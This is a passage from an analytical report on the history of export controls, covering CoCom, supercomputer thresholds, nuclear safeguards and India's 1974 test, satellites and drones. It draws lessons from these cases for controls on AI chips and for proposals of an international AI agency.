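Ten years before the scandal, a Pentagon task force had argued that governments were controlling the wrong things. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the group, and its 1976 report on technology exports is named after him. The report distinguished a product from the knowledge of how to design and manufacture it. A country that learns to make computers can keep making and improving them without anyone's permission, which it can't do just by buying one.

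The group therefore wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export: detailed instruction in designing and making an item; "keystone" equipment, meaning the manufacturing, inspection or testing machines that a production line cannot do without; and products that came with sophisticated information about how to operate or apply them. The group was less worried that an enemy would take a finished product apart and copy it. It did not expect to keep this knowledge from the Soviet Union forever. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) describes the aim as preserving lead time, the number of years by which one side is ahead.

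This scheme gave little weight to promises about end use. Licensing officials had relied on separating civilian buyers from military ones and on safeguards against misuse. According to a review in Phenomenal World of Daniels and Krige's history of export controls, the Bucy report turned attention to what a technology could do for an army, whoever bought it. That makes sense for know-how, because an inspector can check whether a machine is still making tractor parts but cannot watch what an engineer does with a skill learned five years ago, and the seller cannot take the skill back.

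The argument was hard to limit, however, because manufacturing knowledge serves both civilian and military production. A rule based on potential use therefore covers far more than one based on actual buyers. Bucy's group thought even commercial computers should be controlled, because their wide use would improve the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology. It also wanted neutral countries to receive only what the United States would be willing to send to communist ones. As Levin and colleagues point out, that would have put every country outside CoCom under much the same embargo as the Soviet Union. The Pentagon turned the report's approach into an 800-page list of militarily critical technologies. In the 1980s it still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

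Toshiba's milling machines fit the Bucy report's idea of keystone equipment well, since a few of them could make propellers for a whole fleet. The lithography machines that print today's chips also fit it well. AI chips are harder to classify. By Bucy's reasoning they are mere products, because owning one does not teach anybody how to make another. But they are also the equipment used to make AI models, and a trained model can be used without further permission from the chip's seller.

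### How far CoCom held the Soviet Union back

American officials disagreed about the size of the Soviet lag and about how much of it the controls had caused. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. In 1986 the CIA put the lag in semiconductors at eight to nine years. It called export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management.

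The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology despite the controls. A CIA official told Congress in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. By then, about a thousand KGB agents were assigned to steal it. These figures show that the embargo leaked but was still a real obstacle, since the Soviet Union would not have run such a large operation to get technology it could freely buy. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the controls had an effect is how hard Moscow lobbied against them.

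How the Soviet economy used the technology probably mattered more than the Western limits. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but years later a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Installing unfamiliar equipment put factory managers' quotas at risk. By the time a factory finished copying a Western production line, the West had already moved on to newer technology.

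The timing of the controls offers a rough test of their effect. The United States relaxed them in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and Levin and colleagues note that the Soviet lag in advanced technology persisted throughout. If the embargo had been the main cause of the lag, the gap should have closed noticeably in the years of relaxation. The Defense Department's figures show that it did narrow, but the department attributed this to Soviet acquisition efforts, including theft, and it was also the agency asking for stricter controls. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno consider authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capability. The evidence supports little more than a delay of a few years in particular items, above all production equipment.

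### Lind and Mastanduno on China

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for the current controls on China. The first is that the list of controlled goods grows, because each foreign crisis produces demands to punish the rival and no politician gains by defending a short list. Officials in the Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning few controls, strictly enforced. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno: "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard". A longer list is harder to enforce and costs the allies more.

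Their other two lessons are that controlled goods get through anyway and that enforcement turns allies against each other. They expect both problems to be worse with China. The Soviet Union had trouble using what it obtained, whereas Chinese firms compete in world markets and have repeatedly improved foreign technologies and come to dominate the industry, as they did with solar panels. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom countries' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Soviet forces threatened every European member of CoCom, while the Netherlands, home of the lithography firm ASML, faces no direct threat from China. CoCom also has no equivalent today, so Washington negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese firms have used the delays to stockpile.

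The comparison leaves out two differences that favour the present controls. First, French toolmakers could undercut American ones in 1976, but ASML has no rival in extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Second, eight milling machines were enough to cause a crisis in NATO, whereas training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so smuggling a few crates of them does less harm. Lind and Mastanduno already address the second point, citing reports of chips smuggled by the thousand.

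They advise against founding a new CoCom, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides, and some might refuse to join. Galeev and Sastry read the same history and want stronger multilateral institutions and a registry of where exported AI chips are. They argue that CoCom failed most often because it lost track of goods after they left the factory. The milling machine case only partly supports this argument. Officials were deceived before the machines left Japan, so a registry would have falsely listed them as eight harmless machine tools at a Leningrad utility.

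### A Cray for the Indian weather service

Like AI chips, supercomputers perform general-purpose arithmetic that a weather forecaster or a weapons designer can use, which makes them a closer parallel than milling machines. In the 1980s, American and Japanese firms built nearly all the fastest supercomputers. A government could know where every one of them was, because the firms sold few, each filled a good part of a room, and the buyer needed the maker's engineers to keep it running.

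India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but the US government feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. After long negotiations, the United States approved the Cray X-MP/14, a less powerful model than India had requested, and Cray delivered it to New Delhi in 1988. The conditions of the sale confined the machine to weather and related research, limited who could use it, and provided for American personnel to oversee its operation. Enforcing these rules on use was practical because there was one machine at one address and Cray could stop servicing it.

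India disliked the terms, and Washington was reluctant to approve a second Cray for a research institute in Bangalore. That reluctance gave India a reason to build a substitute. In 1988 the Indian government set up its own centre for advanced computing, which unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its designers linked many cheap processors that they could buy abroad, instead of building one very fast processor as Cray did.

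### The threshold in millions of operations a second

For computers in general, officials needed a number, as they now do for AI chips with total processing performance. They used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor, the calculation was

rating = R × (1/3 + W/96)

where R is the number of operations in millions per second and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. In a computer whose processors share a memory, the fastest processor counted in full and each of the others as three-quarters.

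The US government had long treated anything above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, and in 1994 it raised that threshold to 1,500. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system, which took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into tiers. Tier 3 had about fifty members, among them Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Sales to military users in these countries, and to those involved in nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, while sales to civilian users needed one only above 7,000. The White House then raised the limits four times in eighteen months.

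| In force or announced | Military buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

By the mid-1990s, officials were trying to keep up with the market. Manufacturers were building powerful computers from the same mass-produced microprocessors used in desktop machines, and those processors kept getting faster. A computer needed nine processors rated at 300 MTOPS each to exceed the limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but only two rated at 1,200. In 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the limit with a single processor, and used the export restriction to advertise its speed. Shops sold such computers by the hundred thousand, too many for a licensing office to track.

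Clustering was the other difficulty. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, working at NASA, connected sixteen ordinary PC processors with standard network cable and free software, and made them work on one problem together. Anyone could copy the method. A buyer who could not get one computer above the threshold could order several below it and link them after delivery, and no single sale would need a licence. Clusters were slower at tasks in which the processors must constantly exchange data, so they did not replace every supercomputer. But the threshold applied to a machine as sold, and buyers increasingly assembled the machine themselves. (The 2026 rule on renting out AI chips counts the total for the data centre instead.)

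### Four computers for Chelyabinsk-70

The 1996 system relied on exporters to judge whether their buyers were civilian. If they judged that a buyer was, they could ship a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS without a licence.

The Russian government asked for American computers for two nuclear weapons laboratories, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, to help maintain its arsenal without nuclear tests. The American firms IBM and Convex applied for licences. According to congressional testimony summarised by FAS, the administration returned the applications without approving or refusing them, so the companies could apply again.

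The Arms Control Association reports that in September 1996 the Californian firm Silicon Graphics sent four computers worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence, through a distributor in Moscow. The company said it had thought the buyer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, was an ordinary scientific institute. But a year earlier the Commerce Department had published a guide to Russian military sites for American exporters. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* quotes the guide's entry on Chelyabinsk, which gave the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian one.

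Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that Silicon Graphics had known exactly where the machines were going. As proof he offered a company memo that gave the institute's official name (Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*). The memo shows that the company knew its customer's name, but doesn't prove that it knew what the customer did. The case still reflects badly on the system, because that information was in a government handbook and the seller had an obvious reason not to look. In January 2003 the company pleaded guilty to two felony charges. It paid a $1 million criminal fine and $182,000 in civil penalties, according to BIS's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003).

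Russian officials made the sale public in early 1997 and also announced that Arzamas-16 had bought an IBM supercomputer in Europe. The Commerce Department responded with a list of institutions to which exports always required a licence, and RFE/RL reported that both laboratories were on it.

Congress went further in the defence act for 1998, requiring exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. Commerce and the other agencies concerned had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. After delivery, Commerce had to check that the computer was where it was supposed to be. The president could still raise the threshold, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60.

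These checks took the judgement away from the seller, but they also created a great deal of work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reviewed 938 proposed sales to supposedly civilian buyers for its report *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. A visit after delivery could confirm only that a computer was in the right building. To learn what it was calculating, someone had to be there while it ran, as the Americans were in New Delhi, and that was not feasible for hundreds of machines.

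### What the supercomputer limits delayed

American manufacturers' own cheaper products undermined the limits on supercomputers, because the controls did not cover these products and they could soon do the same work. Foreign competition was not the cause. In 1998 GAO's *Export Controls* found that subsidiaries of American firms dominated the overseas market and that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in Tier 3 countries.

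Milhollin testified that the Silicon Graphics machines had four to ten times the computing power of anything the Russians had had before. Between January 1996 and January 2001, the military limit for Tier 3 rose from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that obeyed the rules would have waited roughly two years for a fourfold increase and three years for a tenfold increase.

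That is probably an upper estimate, because Milhollin was campaigning for tighter controls and the laboratory could have linked smaller computers in the meantime. A delay in computing also does not delay weapons by the same amount. Chelyabinsk-70's scientists had designed warheads on far slower machines for four decades, since the laboratory opened in 1955.

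## Nuclear exports under promises of peaceful use

Exporters of nuclear technology at first sold it in return for promises of peaceful use, whereas CoCom's members started by refusing sales. The nuclear exporters began to withhold the most dangerous items only after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium in that device came from a research reactor that Canada had given India on a promise of peaceful use.

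### The Acheson-Lilienthal report on inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson how governments might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the group's chairman, David Lilienthal. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It rejected the obvious plan, a treaty outlawing atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it.

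Their main reason was that atomic power and bombs require much of the same work. A country could mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors in full view of the inspectors without breaking any rule, and then turn to making bombs. Until then, its neighbours would have only its promise not to build them, and the fear that it might cheat would give those neighbours a reason to start secret work of their own.

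The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. They would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. But good scientists would not want a career in policing. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students.

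Barnard and colleagues still wanted inspection, but they wanted inspectors to have much less to check. They proposed that an international authority take over uranium mining and the plants that make bomb material, and leave the safer work to nations. Anyone making a bomb has to start with uranium, because it is the only substance found in nature that can sustain a chain reaction. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not need to determine its purpose, because having one would already be a breach.

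The United States took a revised version, the Baruch plan, to the United Nations later that year, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* (Hafeez, 2024), India objected that the plan would prolong the American monopoly. Governments then built national programmes, which the consultants had thought inspectors could not make safe.

### Reactors in return for pledges

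In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed the programme later called Atoms for Peace. The United States would help other countries with reactors, fuel and training if they promised not to use the help for weapons. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, so American secrecy was protecting less than it had in 1946.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Under its statute, it was to spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help served no military purpose. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the agency's first safeguards (the records and inspections that confirm peaceful use) covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

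India arranged to get its reactor before the agency existed. NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the agreement of 28 April 1956, under which Canada designed and manufactured a research reactor as foreign aid, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum.

CIRUS needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) explains that a country using natural uranium does not have to import enriched fuel and accept the conditions that come with it. The United States supplied the first 19 tonnes of heavy water.

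India pledged peaceful use to both suppliers, in clauses that did not mention explosives. It promised Canada that it would use the reactor and "any products resulting from its use" for peaceful purposes only, as quoted by Itty Abraham and M.V. Ramana in Frontline. It promised the United States that it would use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", according to the State Department cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974).

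Both suppliers also had little ability to check how India used their exports. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on the reactor as lax and those on the heavy water as weak. In a US memo also published by the Archive, one official explains that Canada and India negotiated the reactor agreement before anyone put much stress on safeguards, and that Canada could not insert them into a later supplement.

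### India's "peaceful" explosion

All reactors that burn uranium make plutonium, because some uranium nuclei absorb a neutron and change into it. Chemists can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Hafeez reports that India opened a plant for this in 1964, using a design it had bought from an American firm. That November, Prime Minister Shastri spoke in parliament of nuclear devices that could dig tunnels and clear away mountains. Abraham and Ramana point out that American and Soviet weapons laboratories had promoted the idea first, as "peaceful nuclear explosions", to give their work a constructive purpose.

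India and its suppliers knew more than three years before the test that they read the pledge differently. Around 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned it not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In November 1970 the United States told India that it would not regard an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, whatever its purpose. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, as Firstpost reported in 2022.

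On 18 May 1974 India set off its nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert, and All India Radio announced an explosion "for peaceful purposes". This was hardly credible as an account of the project, since the same device could serve as a weapon and India never used one for digging. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the team, admitted that it had been a weapons test. The claim that the explosion complied with the contract was harder to dismiss, because India had pledged peaceful use and the United States itself had promoted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes.

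The Nixon administration disagreed with India in private but stated officially that the test had violated no agreement. It imposed no sanctions and kept supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station, which American engineers had built. (Hafeez suggests that the plutonium came from Tarapur, but the American cables and the Nuclear Museum point to CIRUS.) An official argued in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) that Washington had to raise the matter because it had warned India against this step and other countries were watching. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, Indian Nuclear Explosion; World Food Conference; Pacific Coast Tankers* (1974).

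Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment as a penalty, but the Soviet Union took over as supplier. CIRUS ran until 2010, according to the National Security Archive.

### Suppliers' lists, full inspection and an exception

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 had already addressed the wording for countries that joined it, but India never signed. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices" and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

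Some exporters, above all France, had not signed either. Canadian officials told the British that their attitude to a suppliers' club would depend on whether France took part, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 18-21 from FCO 66751* (2023). France did take part, and in 1975 seven governments began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 1978 they published guidelines with a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel, heavy water, and equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Selling anything on the list triggers safeguards, and the buyer's government has to promise not to use it for nuclear explosives of any kind. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium-extraction plants, even to buyers who made that promise. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group added a list of dual-use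 goods.

Safeguards still left a gap because they applied only to particular plants. An agreement between Canada, India and the IAEA, for example, covered one power station in each country and the nuclear material that passed between them or that they produced. India could run other reactors without inspection and, as the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* explains, was free to use their plutonium in bombs.

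Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, and ended cooperation with any such buyer that tested a nuclear device. India refused full-scope safeguards, so the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur, although it had guaranteed supplies for thirty years, and arranged for France to take over. The NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale in 1992. When France adopted the rule in 1993, India turned to China and soon had a supplier again.

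In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, which Washington increasingly valued as a partner against China. Congress exempted India from the full-scope requirement, and the NSG did the same in September 2008. India opened its civilian plants to inspectors but kept eight of its twenty-two power reactors outside the arrangement. Supporters of the deal argued that India already had nuclear weapons and that some inspection was better than none. Hafeez, who works at a research institute in Islamabad, objects that exceptions made for political convenience weaken the whole system. Canadian Manufacturing reported that Canada also resumed nuclear trade with India, but only for facilities under IAEA safeguards.

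### How inspectors account for plutonium

Safeguards consist largely of bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If the operator has kept honest records and nothing has gone missing, the result should be close to zero.

Inspectors who know how much heat a reactor produced can estimate how much plutonium its spent fuel should contain, and check the operator's figures against that estimate. A reactor like CIRUS makes roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat it produces. In a year with 250 days of operation at its full power of 40 megawatts, CIRUS would make about 10 kilograms, slightly more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

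While the plutonium is still inside fuel rods, inspectors can count the rods, seal the containers and leave cameras running. Keeping track of it becomes harder once chemists dissolve the fuel, because the plutonium in a liquid can't be measured exactly. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. In 1972, Canada's nuclear regulators thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Outsiders had no full account of the Indian stock, and two weeks after India's 1974 test Canadian specialists thought it might exceed 100 kilograms, according to the US Embassy in Ottawa's *Technical Aspects of Indian Nuclear Text* (1974).

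Accounting can reveal discrepancies even from a distance. Foreign Policy compared India's known production and imports of heavy water with what its reactors needed. By 1985 the reactors needed 157 tonnes more than India appeared to have. India could legally use 136 tonnes of its supply only in inspected reactors, which raised the shortfall for the uninspected ones to 293 tonnes. The largest credible error in the estimates was about 60 tonnes. India denied both diversion and secret imports, and the arithmetic alone could not show which had taken place. The Wisconsin Project later described secret shipments of Chinese, Soviet and Norwegian heavy water.

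### Chips compared with nuclear material

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number, whereas small amounts of plutonium can be lost in a plant's pipes. Fewer companies are also involved in making chips. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the NSG's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

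Chip suppliers keep some influence over buyers because buyers soon want newer chips. Belfield argues that this makes chips hard to stockpile. In this way, chips are more like the fuel for Tarapur, which India had to keep buying, than the CIRUS reactor, which kept working for 36 years after the test. But an ageing chip still works, unlike a reactor that has run out of fuel.

Nuclear work changes the material in ways inspectors can measure. Fuel that has been in a reactor contains plutonium, and an enrichment plant sheds particles that inspectors collect with cotton swabs. Training a model does not change the chips, so an inspector who counted a data centre's chips at the beginning and end of a month would find the same number whether the chips had trained a model for designing weapons or one for forecasting the weather. The trained model is a file, which its owner can copy or send abroad without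 reducing any stock an inspector could count. Checks built into the chips might record what they were used for.

The amount that matters is also less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. Physics limits how far designers can reduce the plutonium a bomb needs. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability, so a limit that is strict today may be loose in a year.

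### Proposals for a nuclear-style AI regime

Belfield proposes a similar combination of agency and treaty for AI. An international AI agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs and monitor them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met those standards. This resembles the 1978 Act's rule for reactors. A country now denied chips outright could regain access by accepting inspections. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China and to grow slowly, as the IAEA did. The IAEA had no model agreement for full inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

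In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a system that could halt all training above a set amount of computing. It would include chip registries, production quotas and limits built into the hardware. They cite the nuclear regime as evidence that treaties, verification and institutions can together contain a dangerous technology. They accept that some of the hardware is not ready and that experts would have to revise the threshold regularly.

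Belfield sorts the criticism of an "IAEA for AI" into three arguments, one of which is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that many governments already see AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing new models will provide evidence about how serious the threat is. This reply may be too hopeful, because governments that accept the same test results can still disagree about how much risk to take.

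Critics also object that AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that training is physical, since by 2030 the largest run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. This is a good answer for training but a poor one for finished models, which are far harder to control than plutonium because anyone who steals one can copy it. Belfield concedes that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

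The third argument is that the IAEA has failed, but Belfield cites assessments that call it remarkably successful. India's test is weak evidence for either side, because no IAEA inspector was tracking nuclear material at CIRUS when the reactor made the plutonium for the test.

A more serious difficulty, which Vaynman and Volpe raised, is that inspectors of a widely used technology see too much that is unrelated to the inspection. Nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, but AI data centres serve banks, hospitals and armies at once. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets, and suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips for tampering. That would protect the secrets, but it would confirm peaceful use only if the chips kept a trustworthy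 record of their work.

Belfield also expects resentment from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective regulation of advanced AI when he wrote. A chip agreement, like the NPT, would divide countries into those that may have a powerful technology and those that may not.

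## Satellites and armed drones, where buyers turned to other suppliers

American companies led the market for commercial satellites in the late 1990s and made some of the most capable military drones of the 2010s, but foreign companies could build both too. When the US government restricted exports, many buyers turned to those foreign companies. Opponents of AI chip controls now cite both cases as warnings.

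### Why Congress classed satellites as munitions

The State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. An arms embargo also bars weapons sales to China. The government treated commercial satellites as weapons from 1976 until 1996, when it moved them to the Commerce Department's list (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*).

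American firms were then launching some of their satellites on Chinese rockets. Each launch needed a presidential waiver, and armed guards watched the satellite until it left the ground. Two of these rockets failed, in 1995 and 1996. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee. It invited engineers from Hughes and Loral, the American companies whose satellites had been on board, but no US officials.

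Launch rockets have much in common with ballistic missiles. According to The Space Review, a congressional review found that the companies had given China technical information without the required State Department licences. In 1998 Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. The companies had passed on know-how about rockets, the kind of export the Bucy report had warned about most, but Congress responded largely by restricting satellites.

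Congress also required officials to monitor foreign launches of American satellites, but the requirement was poorly targeted. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, gives an example from Russia. The manufacturer had to guard a table built to hold its satellite even after technicians had moved the satellite onto the rocket, but nobody had to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for an American launch vehicle.

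### "ITAR-free" satellites and the American market share

The munitions rules also applied to foreign products containing American parts, so a European satellite with a single American component could not go to China without US government permission. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising a satellite as "ITAR-free", meaning it contained no parts covered by these rules. A Chinese rocket launched one of these satellites in April 2005. According to an article in The Space Review, Alcatel's market share doubled from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

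Estimates of what American firms lost come from several sources. Hoffner cites two government surveys of space companies, published in 2007 and 2014. The Space Review based its figure on conversations with satellite executives. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* compares the share of orders before and after the change.

| Source | Period | Estimated loss |
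|---|---|---|
| 2007 government survey | 2003–2006 | $2.35 billion in foreign sales |
| 2007 government survey | 1996–1998 to 2002–2005 | US share of satellite manufacturing down from 63% to 41% |
| The Space Review | Since 1999 | $2.5 to $6.0 billion in sales |
| Freethink | Late 1990s to 2000 | US share of communications satellite orders down from about 80% to about 50% |
| 2014 government survey | 2009–2012 | $988 million to $2 billion in foreign sales |

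The surveys' figures come to about $590 million a year for 2003–2006 and $250 million to $500 million a year for 2009–2012. Both surveys relied on answers from companies that stood to benefit from looser rules.

Hoffner thinks export law gets too much of the blame. The telecommunications bubble burst soon after the rule changed, and the satellite companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. The American share of manufacturing revenue was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than before the change, although satellites were still on the munitions list. By then Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had scrapped its ITAR-free range. A State Department investigation found that the most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been ITAR-free, because several American suppliers had sold parts to Thales without the licences they needed.

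The timing suggests that the rule mattered more than Hoffner allows, at least in the early years. Hoffner points out that satellite revenue is counted in the year of launch, usually three or more years after the sale. The low share of 2002–2005 would then mostly reflect orders from around 1999 to 2002, just after the change. Freethink's figures also show orders falling in 2000, before the 2001 recession. But the same delay means that the record share of 2013 reflects orders placed several years earlier, when the rule was still in force. American manufacturers probably lost a good many orders for a few years because of the rule, but suffered no lasting damage to their position.

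### What the reform of 2014 changed

In their 2012 assessment, the Departments of Defense and State concluded that the munitions controls on commercial satellites were not protecting national security, because buyers could get equivalent satellites elsewhere. They still wanted some controls because even a basic satellite could give a country with little space experience its first military communications or a way to jam other satellites. They asked Congress to let the president move such satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible system.

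President Obama signed the law that allowed this in January 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce, and the move took effect in November 2014. It made exports to allies easier, but the ban on exports to China stayed and still covered foreign satellites with any American part, however minor. Because China had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, Hoffner doubts that competition from them was the real reason for the reform. Hoffner points instead to shrinking military space budgets and a boom in commercial launches.

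These figures don't measure whether the ban held China back. China launched the first test satellite of its own navigation system in 2000, and Hoffner calls for research into how much the American rules slowed China's space industry.

### How a missile agreement came to cover drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members and also covers delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains how the regime sorts these systems.

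Category I contains rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members promise to apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these, whatever their purpose, and never to export the factories that make them. Category II contains less sensitive items, including any other unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever its payload. Members have more freedom to approve exports in this category.

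*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants the regime loosened, traces the two numbers to a Pentagon working group in 1983. A specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The 300 kilometres came from a map of Korea, the most compact region where such missiles seemed likely to spread.

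The MTCR exempts aircraft with a pilot on board, so it does not apply to the F-16 fighter, which can carry a nuclear bomb much further than 300 kilometres. But the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that flies far more slowly, is in Category I. The rule made more sense for cruise missiles, which are also unmanned aircraft, than for a drone that returns to its runway.

### Buyers who went to China, Israel and Turkey

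The Congressional Research Service names only Britain, France, Germany and Italy as countries to which the United States had exported Category I drones. Other countries could buy from China and Israel, neither of them an MTCR member. *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation* (Lin-Greenberg, 2016) describes reported drone sales by China to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Iraq, Pakistan and Nigeria, and by Israel to Russia. Jordan, a close American partner, also turned to China after the United States repeatedly refused to sell it armed drones.

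Turkey built its own armed drones. Washington had refused to sell it American ones, both as a political choice and because of the MTCR. MTCR restrictions seem to be only part of the reason Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones, rather than American ones, when Russia invaded in February 2022, although CSIS blames them. The Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, so the regime's presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone of the same size.

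Refusing a sale also meant giving up the rules on use that would have come with it. Foreign governments that receive American Category I drones must consult the United States periodically about how they use them and cannot transfer them without permission. CSIS points out that Chinese drones come without such restrictions.

### The reinterpretations of 2020 and 2025

From 2017, the United States proposed that MTCR members make slower drones easier to export. In a fact sheet on its new drone policy, the U.S. government promised to "avoid ceding export opportunities to competitors". The other members did not agree to a change, so in July 2020 the Trump administration decided on its own to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II. The change covered the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's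 *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), the State Department official in charge, presented the change as a way of applying the presumption of denial responsibly.

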